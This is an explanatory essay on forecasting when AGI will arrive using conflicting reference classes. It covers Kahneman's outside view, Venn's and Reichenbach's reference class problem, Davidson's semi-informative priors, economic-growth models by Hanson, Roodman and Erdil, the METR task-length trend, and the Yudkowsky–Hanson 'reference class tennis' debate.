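# Weighing conflicting reference classes for the arrival of AGI

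## What a reference class is, and why AGI has too many of them

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one being predicted. An insurer pricing a policy for a young driver looks at the accidents of other young drivers, and an engineer estimating how long a tunnel will take can look at how long other tunnels took. Forecasters have applied the same method to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, software that can do any mental work a person can do. They have compared it with mathematical conjectures, earlier inventions and the great economic revolutions, and have gotten very different answers.

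*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023), written for the research group Epoch AI, collected five quantitative models of the arrival date. The median, the year by which the chance of arrival reaches one half, was 2052 in one model, 2064 in another, after 2100 in two more, and after 3000 in the last. The two early dates came from models of specific technical questions: how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a brain, and when someone could scan and simulate a whole brain. The three late ones came from longer records, such as the pace at which AI researchers have had important insights, or the number of times the world economy doubled between one mode of production and the next. The models forecast slightly different events, as the reviewers warned, but that explains only part of a spread of more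 than nine centuries.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named these two ways of forecasting the inside view and the outside view, after an experience Kahneman had in the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. As Kahneman tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team had met every Friday for about a year and had written an outline and a couple of chapters when he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long other teams had taken from the same point. Fox's own guess had been as optimistic as the others, but he recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had never finished. He could think of none that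 had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and he rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but nobody ever used the book.

The team had taken the inside view, extrapolating from how many chapters they had planned and how long two of them had taken. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies then delayed them. Nobody could have listed these in advance, and each was unlikely on its own, but something of the kind has many chances to happen during a long project. The times Fox remembered for other teams already included their delays, whatever the causes. A forecaster who takes the outside view can therefore allow for setbacks without having to imagine them.

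Kahneman treats the result as a baseline to adjust. In his example, someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York City should guess that her height is the average for women there, and should guess higher after learning that her son is the starting center of his school's basketball team. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke. He claims only that the method shows roughly where the answer lies, and only if the forecaster has chosen the class properly.

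In the textbook case that was easy, because Fox knew several teams that had done the same job and could picture them at the same stage. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) used the story to illustrate a general habit of treating each problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past. In its version, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints, nobody in the room questioned the relevance of Fox's figures, although several of those present were experts in forecasting. Planners of large transport projects also have similar cases to draw on, and Jason Collins's *The outside view* mentions the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail as projects where decision makers used forecasts based on past projects. Such a forecast can be as simple as the average overrun of earlier projects. It works because there are enough past cases that one freak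 result does not dominate the average, and because they are similar enough that the new project is close to a random draw from them.

Without that likeness, the choice of class starts to matter. In an April 2023 interview quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman wondered whether to compare a director's next film with the same director's earlier films or with other people's films in the same genre. He advised using more than one class and looking at the statistics of all of them. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, "you need to do some more thinking".

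### The reference class problem

Philosophers have been doing that thinking since the nineteenth century. The logician John Venn observed in 1876 that every person or event has an indefinite number of properties, and so belongs to as many classes. He asked how likely it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Suppose that 80% of fifty-year-old Englishmen live to sixty-one, and that 20% of people with tuberculosis do (both figures are invented). Smith belongs to both groups, and each frequency is correct for its group. Averaging the two would be arbitrary. If fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis make up only a small part of each group, nearly all or nearly none of them might live to sixty-one without changing either figure much.

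Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, held that a probability is a frequency within a class, so a single event has no probability until someone assigns it to a class. He advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. If the records cover enough fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, a forecaster estimating Smith's chance of dying should use those rather than records of broader groups, because they reflect both his age and his illness. But each added property makes the class more like Smith and leaves fewer people in it, until it contains only Smith, who is still alive and so provides no death rate.

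Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem remains even if a probability is treated as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Anyone who wants beliefs to be reasonable, and not merely consistent with one another, has to explain which evidence should guide them, and therefore which similar cases to consult. This applies to most people who forecast AGI, because they treat probabilities as degrees of belief. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the outside-view model that Epoch AI's staff rated highest, Davidson (2021) describes his numbers as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances".

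Statisticians have partial remedies. A University of Kent blog post discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Edward Cheng to choose between classes with Akaike's Information Criterion, a score that rewards a statistical model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter. The score favours a narrower class only if it improves the fit enough to justify splitting up the data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes predictions about many individuals at once, though they concede that purely statistical tools cannot solve it for a single individual. Both remedies need a large pool of recorded outcomes that includes cases like the one in question. AGI is one event, and its candidate classes, such as conjectures in number theory and revolutions in farming, are not broader and narrower subsets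 of the same data.

Reichenbach's rule breaks down at once. The narrowest class for AGI consists of earlier inventions of AGI, and for as long as anyone is still asking for the date, that class is empty. The natural move is to widen it by one step and take in AGI's nearest relatives, but people disagree about what those are. Davidson settled on four classes:

- ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build
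- high-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020
- technologies that transformed work and society
- notable mathematical conjectures

Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes. One was "crazy-hard ancient ambitions" such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the moon, which people have since done. They also proposed hard business problems, and the time between the first idea of a technology and its realization, such as from Babbage to Turing for computers. Davidson was not sure what probabilities these classes would give.

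The rule cannot rank such classes because most of them are not subsets of one another. Its two requirements, closeness to the case and reliable statistics, also favor different classes. Davidson had his best data on mathematical conjectures but thought them the least informative of the four classes, because he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He considered technologies that transformed society more relevant, but he counted very few, possibly no, past examples with an impact comparable to AGI's.

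### AGI and transformative AI

People disagree about reference classes partly because they disagree about what counts as AGI. For Davidson, it is a program or set of programs that can match every human at nearly all mental tasks, without costing more than a person doing the same work. A collection of narrower systems that together cover all the tasks would therefore count, as would a single versatile system. Because the definition limits cost, a system that matched an accountant at a thousand times the accountant's salary would not qualify.

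Other forecasters predict when transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry, AGI refers to capabilities and transformative AI to effects. The two could arrive years apart, in either order. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, held that AI could transform society without reaching human-level abilities. AGI could also come first, since a system might stay in a laboratory for some time before many people used it. For this reason, *Timelines to Transformative AI* separates the development of AI that could transform society from the transformation itself.

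People still use the two terms loosely. Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, a page with entries from 2026, mentions both as names for the same threshold. But the choice of term affects the forecast, because it makes different reference classes seem natural. Someone who thinks of AGI as a set of abilities will compare it with other goals that researchers have set themselves, while someone who thinks of an economic upheaval will compare it with the industrial revolution, which has happened only once.

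### Probabilities spread over dates

Each of these forecasts is a probability distribution that divides 100% among the possible years of arrival and "never". Forecasters usually report the total probability of arrival by certain years. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built the model with the 2052 median from estimates of the computation in brains and in evolution. In Epoch AI's review, the model's figures were 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. By subtraction, the model gives 39% for the two decades after 2030, 31% for the half-century after that, and 22% for later or never.

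Under the model with a median beyond 3000, AGI still had a 10% chance of arriving by 2060. Across all five models, the cumulative probability reached 10% between 2031 and 2060, so the 10% dates varied far less than the medians.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. Suppose 2030 ends and there is no AGI. The 8% that Cotra's model had placed on the years up to then is gone, and the remaining 92% has to be scaled up to fill the whole. The chance of arrival by 2050 becomes 39 divided by 92, or about 42%. It was 47% before, so the failure has lowered it, but only by a little, because the model had never put much on those early years. (The calculation uses nothing except the absence of AGI. Anything else that people learn about AI in the meantime would call for a further revision.)

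A prior is the probability someone holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the revised probability afterwards. The same number can be both. Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began in earnest, and has since received only yearly reports of the researchers and computing power going into the field, along with the news that AGI has not been built. He asks what that person should believe, focusing mainly on the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 given none by the end of 2020. His central estimate in 2021 was about 8%. This is a posterior because it accounts for the decades of failure to build AGI, but it is also a prior because it leaves out everything about how AI systems work and what they can do. Davidson meant readers to update it on such evidence.

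### From many classes to one forecast

Davidson responds to having too many classes by using several and not relying heavily on any of them. He hopes that weak arguments from different classes will together narrow the range of reasonable answers, even if no single argument would persuade anyone. The work has five steps.

1. List the classes. The list can decide the outcome before any arithmetic starts, and a critic who dislikes the result can always serve up another class, a kind of dispute that has earned the name reference class tennis.
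2. Make them comparable. A record of conjectures gives the share that mathematicians solve each year, while the history of economic revolutions gives a few long gaps between events. The forecaster has to turn both into the same kind of number, for instance the chance that a year of research produces AGI.
3. Weight them by how much they bear on AGI. In a toy example of Davidson's, someone gives little weight to the class of hard computer science problems, on the grounds that AGI is more like a large collection of such problems than like any one of them.
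4. Combine them. Davidson allows either a formal weighted sum or an informal judgment. The choice of formula is no detail: Epoch AI's reviewers found their combined dates even more sensitive to the method of averaging than to the weights.
5. Check the result, against events and against other uses of the same reasoning. Davidson worried that if he treated every ambitious technology of 2020 the way he treated AGI, he might end up predicting an absurd number of transformative inventions within ten years, and he lowered his upper limit on AGI's yearly chance to guard against it.

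## What each reference class says about the date

Most attempts to predict AGI's arrival from past cases draw on technology projects, research effort, the growth of the world economy, or AI's own record. Some give a year, some give a probability, and a few give only an upper or lower limit. The reference classes based on economic growth give a date for a jump in growth, which AI might or might not cause.

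### Technology projects

Davidson's first class contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is trying to build. AGI fits because it has been a central goal of AI researchers since 1956. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson's summary of the longer report, gives examples of how quickly such fields can move. In 1930 physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force, and by 1951 there was a nuclear power plant. In 1927 biologists did not know that DNA carries genetic information, and thirty years later they understood how cells use it to make proteins. In 1900 nobody had managed controlled flight in a heavier-than-air machine, and by 1969 people had walked on the moon.

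The longer report lists eleven achievements of this kind, with a median completion time of 75 years. Counting from 1956, that median gives 2031, but Davidson did not use it as a forecast. He had chosen only fields that succeeded, leaving out unfinished projects such as commercial fusion power, which physicists have pursued for decades. AGI may also be harder than anything on the list.

He worked with a range instead. At the optimistic end, a project like AGI has a 50% chance of success in its first fifty years. Adjusting for the failure to build AGI by 2020 gives a 12% chance by 2036. A more conservative starting assumption, a 25% chance in the first hundred years, gives 4%. In the summary, Davidson used the class mainly to set a lower bound. He favored at least 5% for the first fifty years, which implies at least 1% by 2036 and at least 7% by 2100.

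AGI would also transform work and society, and technologies that do so are rare. Davidson counts two in the last 10,000 years, the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. If every year had the same chance, that would be 1 in 5,000 per year, or about 0.3% for 2021 to 2036. Davidson instead assumes that a transformative technology is twice as likely to appear in a year when technology improves by 2% as in one when it improves by 1%. Technology now improves much faster than it did in ancient times, so the chance for a year like 1957 rises to between 1 in 130 and 1 in 40, depending on how much progress one thinks there has been in all of history.

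AGI is only one of the technologies that could transform society, so its chance of arriving in a given year cannot be higher than the chance that any of them arrives. Davidson put this ceiling at 9% by 2036 and 33% by 2100. The problem is that these figures depend on counting only two past technologies as transformative. Someone who also included electricity and the computer would count four, and the yearly chance would double. Davidson left open the possibility that no past technology matches AGI, in which case the class is empty.

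The third class is other technologies that scientists were working toward in 2020. Davidson used it to avoid forecasting too many breakthroughs at once. Assuming that ten potentially transformative technologies were in progress that year, he expected fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive within ten years. He concluded that the chance of success in the first year of work on any of them should be below 1 in 100. Expecting fewer than 0.25 lowers the limit to 1 in 300. The published ceiling on the probability of AGI is again 9% by 2036 and 33% by 2100. Davidson accepted the principle but had very little confidence in the numbers.

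Mathematical conjectures have much better records. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that the research group AI Impacts gathered from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020, noting when each was posed and, where applicable, settled. Some were still open, so a plain average of the solution times would have ignored the slowest cases. The group instead used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that also counts how long the open cases have lasted so far. The share of conjectures still open halved about every 117 years, which means an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year.

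If AGI had that fixed chance of arriving every year, the probability of its arriving between 2021 and 2036 would be about 9%. Davidson's estimate for that period is lower, at 6%, because his method reduces the yearly chance as years pass without AGI. His estimate for AGI by 2100 is 25%.

Bergal gives several reasons to distrust the 117-year half-life. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the half-life look too short, but conjectures also become famous by resisting proof, which would make it look too long. The record comes mostly from human mathematicians, and AI may change the pace. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April 2026 AI models had solved more than half the problems in a test called First Proof, with varying amounts of human help. Even a perfect record would not remove Davidson's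 doubt about comparing AGI with a theorem, though that doubt would matter less if AGI needs only one more deep insight.

### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

All four classes measure effort in calendar years, so a year in which ten people work on AI counts as much as a year in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson therefore also tried two other units. He calls each unit of effort a trial, meaning one chance to build AGI, and in his central case the first trial has a 1 in 300 chance of success. With one trial per calendar year since 1956, this gives a 4% probability of AGI by 2036.

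To count researchers instead, he needed to know how fast a normal field grows. The number of researchers in the United States rose by an average of 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so he took about 4% as typical and defined a trial as a 4% increase in researchers. In a typical field one trial still takes a year, and the forecast stays the same. AI was growing faster than that. Davidson had no direct count of AI researchers, but the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, showed in 2019 that the number of peer-reviewed papers had grown by about 11% a year for twenty years. Dividing 11 by 4 gives 2.75 trials a year. (The summary prints 3.75, which is a slip.)

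The sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 then contain 44 trials instead of 16, so fast growth brings the date forward. But the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 also contain more trials, 176 instead of 64, and all of them failed. A longer run of failures is a reason to think that each trial has a smaller chance of success. Together, the two effects raise the probability from 4% to about 8%. Davidson's other sources put the growth of the field anywhere from 3% to 21% a year, and over that range the probability runs from about 3% to 11%.

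Davidson counts percentage increases in accumulated work rather than numbers of researchers because research gets harder as a field advances. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a roughly constant rate, so each further percentage of improvement took more people than the last. Under his definition, going from 100 to 200 years of accumulated work counts for as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Without some such adjustment, a rapidly growing field would seem to get an enormous number of new chances every year.

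Davidson measured computation by the largest amount anyone had used to develop a single AI system. To decide how much computation was equivalent to a given amount of research, he used an OpenAI result. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings. If the field was growing by 11% a year, the total amount of research had doubled about once in that time. One doubling of research was therefore equivalent to roughly five doublings of computation, and he defined a trial as a 20% increase in computation.

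The computation used in the largest systems was growing much faster than 20% a year, because chips were getting cheaper and companies were spending more. Davidson assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold by 2036, and he considered budgets of $100 million and $100 billion for that year's largest system. The smaller budget gave a 7% probability of AGI by 2036 and the larger one about 13%, for an average of roughly 10%.

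His published central figure for computation is higher, at 15%, because he averaged in three further calculations based on biology. One gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived by the time a single system has used as much computation as a human brain performs in its first thirty years. The other two use the far larger amount of computation that went into the evolution of the brain, and they leave out all failures from before AI systems had computation on the scale of a brain. Counting fewer failures raises the probability. The usual comparison of 4% for years, 8% for researchers and 15% for computation therefore overstates the effect of the unit, because part of the rise from 8% to 15% comes from a later starting date.

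People who agree about how hard AGI looked in 1956 still reach very different figures when they disagree about what drives research. Someone who thinks that progress comes from bigger computers has good reason to prefer the higher figures. However, the difference depends on continued growth, and neither workforces nor budgets can outgrow the rest of the economy for long. For the years after 2036, Davidson let the number of AI researchers grow at the typical rate and held spending on computation constant.

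### The growth of the world economy

The farming and industrial revolutions can also give a date directly, if something about their timing carries over to the next revolution. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes estimates of world output over the past two million years as a series of growth modes, each with its own doubling time. In the version of the model Hanson preferred when he revised the paper in 2000, output doubles every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode, and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The actual economy was doubling only about every 15 years because, under this model, the world was still partway through a slow changeover from farming to industry.

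Hanson then asked when a fourth, faster mode might begin. The earlier modes lasted very different lengths of time but produced similar amounts of growth, with 8.9 doublings of output for hunting and 7.6 for farming. If industry produced only as many doublings as farming or hunting did, the next mode would have started in 1976 or 1996 respectively. Both dates had passed by the time of the revision, and industry had already produced more than nine doublings. A simpler version of the model, which adds the modes together, gave dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066, plus 2162 if the growth of animal brains over the last 550 million years counts as an earlier mode.

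Each new growth mode was more than a hundred times faster than the one before, so by the same reasoning the economy would double every week or two after another jump of that size. Hanson's dates are for this jump in growth, whatever causes it, and the paper gives no separate date for AGI.

*Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay by the forecaster Ege Erdil, turned Hanson's comparison into a probability. Erdil took the number of doublings in each of the two finished phases from Hanson's paper and counted about ten so far for industry, which is roughly 200 years old. Two cases are too few to pin down an average, so he considered many possible averages, weighted them by how well they fit the record, and simulated how much longer the industrial phase might last. A simple calculation roughly reproduces his result. A phase that has lasted ten doublings might have about a 10% chance of ending in each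 further one, and at that rate the chance that it has ended reaches one half after about seven more. The world economy doubles every twenty years or so, so seven doublings would take around 140 years.

The simulation itself gave a 14% chance that the phase ends within two doublings, or about forty years. Erdil pointed out that raising this to even odds would take evidence six times as likely in a world on the verge of a transition as in one that is not. He did not think progress in AI came anywhere near that when he wrote. He also did not think the lack of a visible speedup counted against a transition, because the earlier ones had given less than half a doubling of warning, which today would be less than ten years.

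To turn the chance of a transition into a forecast for AI, Erdil estimated a 65% chance that AI would cause the transition, and thought that AGI would soon follow if something else caused it. Epoch AI's review lists the resulting probabilities as 3% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 21% by 2100.

These numbers depend on the two cases and on the assumed distribution of phase lengths. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which gives more weight to extremely long phases, and the waiting times became much longer. He preferred the original distribution, partly because the Pareto version allowed for thousands of doublings, more than physics is likely to permit. One reader of the essay objected to the whole exercise, because calling two events "phase shifts" suggests a law behind them when they may have little to do with each other. Erdil agreed that the evidence was scant, but answered that anyone who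 expects growth to continue as before is also relying on a model.

David Roodman, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, looked at the same history and saw one long acceleration instead of steps. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, presented the idea for general readers, and a technical paper of the same date, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, has the mathematics. At its simplest, the model is

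growth rate = s × (size of the economy)^B

where s is a constant. If B were zero, the economy would grow at the same percentage every year. Roodman estimated it at 0.55 from figures going back to 10,000 BCE, which means that whenever the economy doubles, its growth rate goes up by nearly half. The economic explanation is that a larger economy has more people and resources for coming up with new ideas, and once somebody has an idea everyone can use it.

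With growth of this kind, each doubling takes about a third less time than the one before. Even an endless series of such doublings would take a finite number of years, so the economy becomes infinite on a definite date. Roodman added random shocks to the model, so that an epidemic, say, could delay an invention by centuries. These shocks might have let the economy avoid the explosion, but with his estimates it almost never did, and the median year for the explosion was 2047.

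Roodman acknowledges that an infinite economy is impossible, and an earlier forecast of the same type has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing for decades. Roodman treats his own result only as a sign of direction. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, before it reaches some limit, or the economy might collapse after destroying something it needs, such as natural resources.

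A more damaging objection is that recent growth has not kept accelerating, as the model implies it should have. Output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7% a year since 1820. Erdil thought this should count heavily against the model. Roodman replies in the paper that economists have no good theory of why growth should be so steady. Their standard models produce steady growth only when it is assumed, and population growth, the most natural explanation, has fallen by three quarters in the United States since the 1820s. The last two centuries could therefore be a temporary departure from the longer trend. In the post for Open Philanthropy, he notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but says nobody can be sure the present one will.

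The date of AGI depends a good deal on whether economic growth has sped up in steps or along a smooth curve, and the evidence for each is thin. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* cited estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6% a year between 1476 and 1781, and by 2% a year from then until the early 1900s. At 0.6%, an economy doubles in a little over a century, which is much slower than modern growth but much faster than the thousand years or so that farming societies usually needed. Most of that early growth happened before there were factories. Erdil accepted this as evidence for a smoother acceleration. The commenter also suspected that a smooth process with some random noise would often look as if it had moved in steps.

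Better statistics may not settle the matter, because most of the early figures are guesses. Researchers have estimated prehistoric economic output largely from population, and the population estimates are rough too. Erdil noted that the hunting phase might have begun 200,000 years ago instead of two million. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built one of these statistical models doubted that elaborate mathematics gives more insight into such bad data than an informal argument would.

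### AI's own record

The earlier goals of AI research might seem a more natural comparison for AGI. Claude Shannon described how to program a computer for chess in 1950, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, in 1997. Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind has been trying to solve mathematical problems with AI since 2018. Seven years later, in the summer of 2025, one of its models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. As of 2026, AGI has been a goal for seventy years, longer than either of these took to achieve.

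It is hard to decide when an attempt began. The first program to prove mathematical theorems, the Logic Theorist, dates from 1956, and if the attempt began then, the Olympiad result took almost seventy years instead of seven. Researchers also tend to set a target once it has started to look reachable, so the times for such targets will be short and are weak evidence about a goal set at the very beginning of the field. And like Davidson's list of eleven technologies, a list of milestones reached leaves out the ones researchers are still waiting for.

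Hanson tried to avoid this problem by asking about partial progress. In an informal survey that he began in 2012, he asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent of the way, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. At that pace, getting all the way to human-level ability would take two to four centuries. The method is attractive because researchers may well know their own subfield better than they know the future of AI in general. But the respondents were few, many answered before large language models existed, and it is hard to judge what percentage of the way a subfield has come without knowing what remains.

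The insights-based model, built by the research organization Median Group, has the same problem in a more explicit form. Its builders assumed that AI progresses through fundamental insights, which they defined as advances in understanding that improve what AI can do without using more resources. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes them as wanting to separate real technological progress from the effect of spending more on computation, which they thought could not advance the field on its own.

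The model combines a list of past insights with a guess at what fraction of the necessary insights people already have. Each insight on the list is at least as important as the LSTM, a neural network design from the 1990s that made networks better at handling sequences such as text. According to Epoch AI, the modelers fitted a straight line to the number of insights since 1945, so new ones arrive at a constant rate in the model.

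This guess determines the date. If researchers had made half of the insights in the 75 years up to 2020, the other half would take until 2095. If they had made only a tenth, the rest would take another 675 years. The modelers spread their probability over many fractions, including very small ones, which puts the median after the year 3000. They put the probability of AGI at 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100.

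Epoch AI points out that the constant rate could be wrong in either direction. The easiest insights may be gone, or a larger and better-equipped field may find new ones faster. Leaving out computation now looks more serious. If larger systems are responsible for much of the recent progress, the model is missing one of the main causes of what it is supposed to predict.

A fourth approach measures what AI systems can do now and extrapolates the trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives them software and computer tasks and compares their results with how long the same tasks take human experts. In 2020 AI could do tasks that take an expert a few seconds, and by the end of 2024 it could do tasks that take almost an hour. If the trend continued, by 2028 AI would be doing tasks that take an expert several weeks. If several weeks means 120 working hours, task length would double about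 seven times in those four years, or about once every seven months.

At that pace, systems in December 2026 should manage tasks of about ten hours. In fact, the leading ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the trend has roughly held for two years.

Turning the trend into a date for AGI requires a further assumption about how long a task AI must be able to complete. Requiring a working year (about 2,000 hours) instead of a few weeks (120 hours) adds roughly four doublings, which moves the date from 2028 to about 2030 or 2031. The date depends much more on whether success at software tasks carries over to other work. Davidson's definition of AGI covers virtually every cognitive task, and many jobs have no automatic test that shows whether the work is right. The trend could also accelerate. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that AI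 is best at coding and mathematics, which are a large part of AI research, so AI could begin to speed up its own development and make three to five years of progress in less than one.

METR's trend gives by far the earliest date of these approaches. It is also the furthest from an outside view in Kahneman's sense, because the forecast is based only on AI's own recent history. Kahneman's textbook team extrapolated in the same way from only two chapters, whereas the trend in task length already spans a range from seconds to a full working day.

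Davidson's probabilities in the table assume that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. The figures for the phase-transition and insights-based models come from Epoch AI's 2023 review.

| Class | Event | Date or probability | Year of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, ambitious technologies | AGI | At least 1% by 2036, at least 7% by 2100 | 2021 |
| Davidson, transformative technologies | AGI | At most 9% by 2036, at most 33% by 2100 | 2021 |
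| Davidson, other technologies in progress | AGI | At most 9% by 2036, at most 33% by 2100 | 2021 |
| Davidson, mathematical conjectures | AGI | 6% by 2036, 25% by 2100 | 2021 |
| Davidson, effort in calendar years | AGI | 4% by 2036 | 2021 |
| Davidson, effort in researchers | AGI | 8% by 2036 | 2021 |
| Davidson, effort in computation | AGI | 15% by 2036 | 2021 |
| Hanson, growth modes, preferred version | Faster growth mode | 1976 or 1996 | 2000 |
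| Hanson, growth modes, simpler version | Faster growth mode | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 | 2000 |
| Roodman, accelerating growth | Explosion of world output | Median 2047 | 2020 |
| *Phase transitions and AGI* | Transformative AI | 3% by 2030, 8% by 2050, 21% by 2100 | 2023 review |
| Hanson's survey of AI subfields | Human-level ability in each subfield | Two to four centuries in total | From 2012 |
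| Median Group, insights | AGI | 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050, 15% by 2100 | 2023 review |
| METR, task length | Software tasks of several weeks | 2028 | 2025 |

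## Reference class tennis, and how to choose the list of classes

The classes in the last section put AGI anywhere from a few years to several centuries away, so a forecaster who already favors one answer can usually find a class that supports it. Between 2008 and 2010, three bloggers compared the same future event with three sets of past events and reached three incompatible forecasts. One of them, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, called this reference class tennis, because each person answers the other's class with one that favors their own side.

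### Three classes for the same event

They were arguing about the Singularity. Yudkowsky used the word for an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design, gets better at improving it, and eventually far exceeds human ability. A user of the blog LessWrong called taw classed the Singularity with the many beliefs people have held in the coming of a new world, good or evil. Because taw put the success rate of such beliefs at zero, taw gave the Singularity a very low probability. taw also invited readers to name a class in which superhuman AI looked likely, but didn't expect much to come of it.

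Readers proposed several reference classes for AI, including things that experts had declared impossible, such as flying machines, and enormous changes in society, which have happened more than once. One reader replied that taw's own skepticism belonged to the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and that this class had a success rate of zero too.

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson put the next singularity in a reference class with four earlier jumps in growth, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He expected it to speed up the whole economy, whereas Yudkowsky expected a single AI to race ahead.

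Yudkowsky answered both of them in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He wrote that if he had to play reference class tennis, he would choose the class of huge changes in how designs come about. This class has two earlier members, the origin of life and the point at which designs began to come from people as well as from evolution. Before either event, a forecast that the world would go on much as before would have been far too conservative.

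He did not mean this as a serious forecast. If a single AI takes off, people can say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, they can say that it resembled farming, and if nothing happens, they can say that the idea resembled the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. A forecaster needs some view of how AI will develop to know in advance which resemblance matters. Yudkowsky suspected that people usually start from such a view, or from a wish, and then search for a class that supports it.

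### Why homework is easier to predict

Yudkowsky's main argument concerns the evidence that the outside view works. In one experiment, researchers asked one group of people to describe exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, this group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, which only had to name a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which was also when they remembered finishing such work in the past. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had simply assumed they would finish when they did last time.

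To explain why stopping works here, Yudkowsky imagines records of more than 150 assignments that students planned to finish about nine days early but finished only a day or two early. A new student planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. The student now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. The sensible prediction is one day early, whatever reasons the student gives for thinking that this time will be different. The old assignments are as much like the new one as they are like each other, and presumably the same habits were behind all of them, so predicting the next assignment is like predicting the next ball from a barrel after drawing a great many. The records also show that the students' plans are poor predictors of when they finish.

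Hanson's four transitions are spread over hundreds of millions of years and had very different causes, so they are not draws from the same distribution. Yudkowsky thinks a self-improving AI is too different from all of them for the pattern to mean much. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* likewise reserves the term "reference class forecasting" for larger samples and especially close analogies.

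Yudkowsky still found the growth record interesting. He objected more strongly to the accompanying claim that going on to think about the inner workings of a self-improving AI will probably make the forecast worse. Nothing in the history of farming or industry supports that claim. The evidence for it comes from studies of people's forecasts about their shopping and homework, and it doesn't carry over to an event with no set of similar past cases.

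A commenter objected that the evidence goes well beyond homework. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that simple statistical models generally beat experts on politics and foreign affairs, and that experts committed to one big theory did especially badly. Yudkowsky was not surprised that the experts had failed, since they have poor incentives, but he would distrust any models built after the events. Tetlock's result extends the range of questions on which a simple rule beats expert reasoning. But political forecasters answer many similar questions, so the result is weak evidence about a class with four members.

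The barrel argument is a good reason to use more than one class, but a weaker reason to ignore small and mixed classes altogether, because poor evidence can still count for a little. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make weak, vague predictions, for example that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. In *The Weak Inside View* he describes this as predicting a qualitative speedup, whereas his opponent was only extending a graph. His prediction has no date, so it doesn't help someone who needs the chance of AGI by 2036.

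### Hanson's replies

Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion. He said that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that saying a kind of argument tends to be weak does not forbid anyone from making it. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually engaged with the arguments. But the 2008 post had told readers to expect excuses for treating the next singularity as an exception, and had suggested that people like the inside view because it lets them show off. Yudkowsky thought that readers could hardly weigh an argument fairly if accepting it would make them look vain.

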